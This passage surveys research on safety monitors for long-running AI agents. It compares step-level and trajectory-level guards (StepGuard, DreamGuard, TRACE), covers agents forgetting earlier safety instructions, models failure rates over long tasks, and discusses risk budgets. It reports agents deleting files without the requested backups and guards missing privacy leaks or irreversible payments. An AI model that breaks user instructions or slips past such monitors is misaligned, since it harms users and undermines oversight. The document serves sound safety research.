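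Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, a collection of runs in which risk builds up gradually. On held-out SafetyDrift runs, it caught 96.3% of unsafe runs and flagged 3.7% of safe ones. It intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of the unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps ahead. Every detection and false-alarm rate reported for SafetyDrift is a multiple of 1/27, which suggests that the test had only about 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. On three other collections, where most hazards are immediate, DreamGuard caught 74% to 77% of unsafe runs and flagged 10% to 29% of safe ones. On one of these, ASSE-Security, it intervened early in only 35% of unsafe runs.

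An early warning may also reflect the kind of task more than how the run is going. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that in one failure-prediction dataset, almost every comparison behind the reported accuracy was between runs of different tasks. Early in a run, the predictions were barely better than chance at distinguishing good from bad runs of the same task.

In a live test with 100 cases and at most six steps per case, DreamGuard raised the share of unsafe cases handled safely from 19% to 73%. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from 94% to 90%.

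False alarms add up over a run just as failures do, so a guard that rarely stops a safe action can still interrupt most long runs. Lin and colleagues account for this by setting the threshold from the highest score in each safe run, so that the target false-alarm rate applies to complete runs. But a longer run has more chances to reach a high score, so a threshold set on short runs would probably cause too many false alarms on long ones.

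### Judging the whole record

In *TRACE*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe that every step of a run can look safe even though the run as a whole is dangerous. Their guard reads the full record of the run and summarises the evidence of risk in 16 vectors. A second component then reads both the record and this summary and estimates the probability that the run is unsafe.

Hong and colleagues built TRACE on each of four language models. With one of them, it judged 92% to 93% of cases correctly in three collections. In one of these collections, Pre-Ex-Bench, it caught 89% of unsafe cases and flagged about 6% of safe ones, a rate inferred from the reported figures.

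TRACE did much worse on longer material. Hong and colleagues took cases from LongSafety, whose contexts average about 5,400 words, and sorted them by how the evidence of risk was distributed. They compared TRACE with MAGE, a guard that keeps a short written memory and updates it during the run.

| Where the evidence lies | TRACE, correct | MAGE, correct | Unsafe cases TRACE caught |
|---|---|---|---|
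| A few risky passages in a long harmless text | 70% | 61% | 61% |
| An early cue that matters only much later | 71% | 52% | 63% |
| Passages that are harmful only in combination | 70% | 50% | 61% |

TRACE's lead is largest in the last two rows, as expected if a running memory drops early details before their importance is clear. But TRACE still missed almost 40% of unsafe cases and, judging by its scores, flagged 22% to 23% of safe ones.

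Hong and colleagues also tested the effect of context length directly. As the context grew from nothing to more than 8,000 words, TRACE's safety rate fell from about 79% to 76% and MAGE's from about 78% to 55%. They added each context's paragraphs in order of relevance to the safety issue, so the longer versions mostly added less relevant text. The test therefore measures whether a guard can ignore such text, but not whether it can track a danger that grows with every step.

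TRACE's misses included private information reaching the wrong recipient and an irreversible payment. Its false alarms included authorised actions that merely sound dangerous, such as a user turning off their own home alarm.

### What each kind of check offers

| | StepGuard | DreamGuard | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Each call before it runs (or a complete record) | Each call before it runs | The complete record |
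| Reads | Request, tools, full history, proposed call | Request, condensed history, latest result, proposed call | Full record |
| Gives | Safe or unsafe, type of risk | Pass, hold or block | Probability that the run is unsafe |
| Unsafe cases caught | 86% | 74–96% | 61–89% |
| Safe cases flagged | 22% | 4–29% | about 6–23% (implied) |

The test sets differ, so the rates don't rank the guards.

Supporters of action checks argue that agents can delete files, leak credentials or move money, and that even a perfect verdict on the finished record would come too late to reverse some of this. Supporters of trajectory checks reply that action checks can miss harm because the evidence is often spread over steps that are harmless individually.

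Action checks happen earlier, while trajectory checks use more of the record. A guard could combine these advantages by processing the whole record before every action, but unless it can reuse its earlier work, the total amount of text it processes grows with the square of the number of steps. DreamGuard avoids this by condensing the history. Hong and colleagues leave a version of TRACE that works during a run to future research.

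In a test on ASSE-Security, DreamGuard's condensed history mainly helped by reducing false alarms. Without it, the guard caught every unsafe run but also flagged 74% of safe ones, compared with 10% for the full version.

### Safety instructions that agents forget

An action can also be unsafe only because of something the user said much earlier. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 103 scenarios. In one, the user asks the agent to delete a data file but to back it up first. The conversation turns to harmless subjects, such as Kyoto's literature and Bauhaus architecture, and then the user asks the agent to resume the task and delete the file. The backup instruction still applies, and nobody is trying to mislead the agent.

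Each scenario had four versions. The conversation in between was either short or long (about 6,000 tokens), and the instruction was either repeated at the end or not. The table shows how often agents completed the task but broke the safety instruction.

| Model | Short, repeated | Short, not repeated | Long, repeated | Long, not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
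| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |

Neither a long run nor a missing reminder alone raised GPT-5.5's rate of unsafe behavior, but together they raised it twelvefold. In 11.5% of matched pairs of long runs, GPT-5.5 completed the task safely with the reminder and unsafely without it. Shen and colleagues tested only one long length, so their results don't show whether the rate keeps rising as runs get longer.

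They also prove a lower bound that mirrors the upper bound on failures from the section on single actions. If the chance of a violation is at least ε at every safety-critical opportunity, whatever safe history came before, then

chance of a violation within n opportunities ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

The bound counts opportunities to break the rule, not turns of conversation. The 11.5% is an average over scenarios, not a minimum that holds after every safe history, so it can't be substituted for ε to conclude that ten resumed tasks carry a 71% risk. Shen and colleagues also point out that the chance of staying safe forever can be positive if the risk shrinks fast enough, for example by half at each opportunity.

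To keep agents from forgetting safety instructions, STAR-Guard stores each one outside the conversation when the user gives it and repeats it to the agent when a related task comes up. A fixed program then checks the agent's proposed tool calls against the stored rule, for example by confirming that a backup exists before the agent deletes a file. With GPT-5.5, violations in completed tasks fell from 12.4% to zero and safe completions rose from 76% to 94%. With Qwen3.5-4B, repeating the instruction alone cut the rate of forgotten instructions from 27.8% to 3.7%.

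Some risk may remain despite zero violations in 515 runs. If runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike, the evidence amounts to 103 independent cases, which is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 3%. The program can also enforce only the rules that the system extracted correctly. Still, STAR-Guard checks single actions, and it works because it retains one important fact from the rest of the trajectory.

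### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The simplest way to predict an agent's behaviour on long tasks is to assume a constant chance of failure per step. The best-known data come from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Its 2025 study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, compares agents' success rates with the time each task takes a human. An agent's 50% horizon is the human completion time of tasks on which it succeeds half the time.

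In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant failure rate for each minute a human would need to do the task. The 50% horizon h, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, is then a half-life, and the chance of success on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h). The chance of completing an hour's work is the same whether it is counted as one task or as six ten-minute tasks, so this model avoids the dependence on step size that affects nested CVaR.

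The model predicts that the horizon for 80% success is about a third of the 50% horizon, but METR found it to be between a sixth and a quarter. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fits the data better. Hamilton's model replaces t/h with (t/h)ᵏ, and the fitted value of k was about 0.6 for most agents. A value below 1 means the hazard, the chance of failing in the next minute given success so far, falls during the task.

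METR's curve is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). The table compares the three curves, with β set to 0.8, which makes the 50% horizon 5.7 times as long as the 80% horizon.

| Task length | Constant hazard | Hamilton's model, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h/100 | 99.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |
| h/10 | 93% | 84% | 86% |
| h | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4h | 6% | 20% | 25% |
| 10h | 0.1% | 6% | 14% |

The models differ most at very high reliability levels, which matter most for safety. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the 99% horizon is about nine minutes under a constant hazard rate and about half a minute under Hamilton's model. Ord notes that Hamilton's model gives 99% horizons a twentieth as long as those from METR's curve, and that the data don't show which is right.

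A falling curve can occur even when the hazard doesn't fall within any task. Suppose the hazard is constant in every task, with a half-life of one hour for half of the tasks and ten hours for the other half. The hard tasks account for most early failures, so the average hazard seems to fall. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that any METR curve with β of at most 1 could be an average of this kind. That covers every case in which the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as METR found. The same curve is also compatible with a hazard that rises within each task.

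Repeated runs help separate these possibilities. With a constant hazard in each task, the chance that four runs all succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task four times as long, so the horizon for four successes should be four times shorter than for one. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that found it only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. In Zhao's model, this implies a k of about 1.6, which means the hazard rises, the opposite of Ord's conclusion.

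That reading assumes that the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this assumption in four experiments with two open models. In each one, doubling the number of requested steps lowered accuracy on the steps both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to explain the largest part of the drop.

### Errors that come in clusters

The chance of error isn't constant in records of single steps either. In software engineering tasks, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) finds that a step is wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For agents that operate a computer, the figures are 5.3% and 58.1%.

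If those software figures held throughout a long run, an average of 4.8% of steps would be wrong. An agent starting from a correct step would complete the next 20 without an error 54% of the time, compared with 37% if errors were equally frequent overall but independent. Clustering therefore makes error-free runs more common, but the runs that do contain errors have more of them on average.

Agents recover from some errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that one coding agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. In its model of hidden errors, an agent's survival over a long run depends mainly on how often it detects and repairs those errors. The paper also notes that hard tasks produce more errors throughout, so errors would cluster to some extent even if one never caused another.

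*Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models. Average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium and 50.5% on long ones, and was 52.1% on very long ones. For most of the models, the early drop was steeper than it would be if every step had the same chance of failure, which the paper attributes to agents persisting in their mistakes. The levelling off on very long tasks doesn't fit a constant chance of failure either, though those tasks may have been easier in other ways.

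### From short safety tests to long tasks

All these results measure task success rather than safety. An agent that fails harmlessly and one that destroys a database both count as failures, while an agent that deletes a file without the required backup may count as a success. Recovery also differs, because an agent can correct a bad edit but can't recall an email it has sent. None of these studies measures a half-life for serious harm.

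The results suggest how much a short safety test can mislead. Suppose an agent breaks a safety rule in 2 of 1,000 test runs of ten actions each. What does this imply for a run of 1,000 actions?

| Assumption | Chance of a violation in 1,000 actions |
|---|---|
| Only 0.2% of tasks ever lead to a violation, always early | 0.2% |
| Every action carries the same risk | 18% |
| The same, but long histories make each action twelve times as risky | 91% |

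These are illustrations, and the factor of twelve comes from instructions that GPT-5.5 forgot. But the short test fits all three rows equally well. The bounds on whole runs require a limit that holds after every history, and a short test contains no long histories.

A tester can narrow the range by running some tests at full length, recording violations at fixed checkpoints, and repeating the same tasks. Zhao shows that checkpoints and repeated tasks give information about task success that a curve of final results can't. Extending this to safety violations is an inference, though the reasoning doesn't depend on what counts as a failure.

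### Four design questions

The theory in the earlier sections is relevant to several choices in designing guards. Most of the conclusions about these choices are inferences, because few experiments have compared the alternatives.

The effect of a per-action risk limit depends on what counts as one action. A script with fifty commands might count as one tool call or fifty. If the limit is a 0.1% chance of failure per action, the bound on the whole script is 0.1% in the first case and about 5% in the second. Since the agent does the same work either way, it seems better to tie the limit to effects, such as files deleted or money spent, though this is an inference. Existing studies use different units. StepGuard counts tool calls, Ord counts human minutes, and Shen and colleagues count opportunities to break a rule.

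DreamGuard carries evidence of danger forward by averaging risk scores over recent steps. In its developers' tests, removing this averaging lowered detection on ASSE-Security from 77% to 70%. But the average can't serve as a risk budget, because it doesn't add up the risk the agent has already taken. Lin and colleagues tried settings in which each step keeps between 35% and 80% of the previous average. Even at 80%, evidence from ten steps ago counts only 11% as much as the newest. If every step scores 0.1, the average stays at 0.1, whereas a running total would reach 1 after ten steps.

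This kind of guard can therefore detect a run that is getting worse, but it would not cap the total risk of a run that stays slightly risky for a long time. A budget for total risk would need scores that are actual probabilities of harm. Lin and colleagues set their thresholds to control false alarms, which doesn't make the scores probabilities. Even with correct probabilities, no filter can both always enforce the limit and never block an acceptable policy, according to the theorem on shields.

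For an owner who bears the total damage, the trajectory is the whole deployment, so the allowance should carry over from one session to the next. This too is an inference. If each session has its own 1% allowance, an agent may have a 63% chance of at least one failure over 100 sessions. Starting a session with a fresh context may still help, since the measured rate of violations was much lower with short histories. But in those short tests, the safety instruction was still in the conversation, and a reset could erase it. A designer who clears the context should therefore store both the rules and the remaining allowance elsewhere.

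An owner with a limit for a whole group of parallel agents needs one allowance shared by the group and a separate limit on how much damage the agents could do at once. Suppose 20 agents each have a 1% chance of failure. As with the steps of a single run, these chances can add up, so the chance that at least one agent fails can be as high as 20%. If the agents always fail together, perhaps because they copied the same mistake, the chance is only 1%, but the damage is twenty times as large.

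If two agents each check that 1% of a shared budget remains and then both use it, the group exceeds its limit although each check was correct. Each agent should therefore reserve its share before acting, and the system should process reservations one at a time. These points follow from the arithmetic of budgets, but the guard studies here didn't test them because they all used single agents. Zheng and colleagues name interactions between agents as a gap in their own tests.
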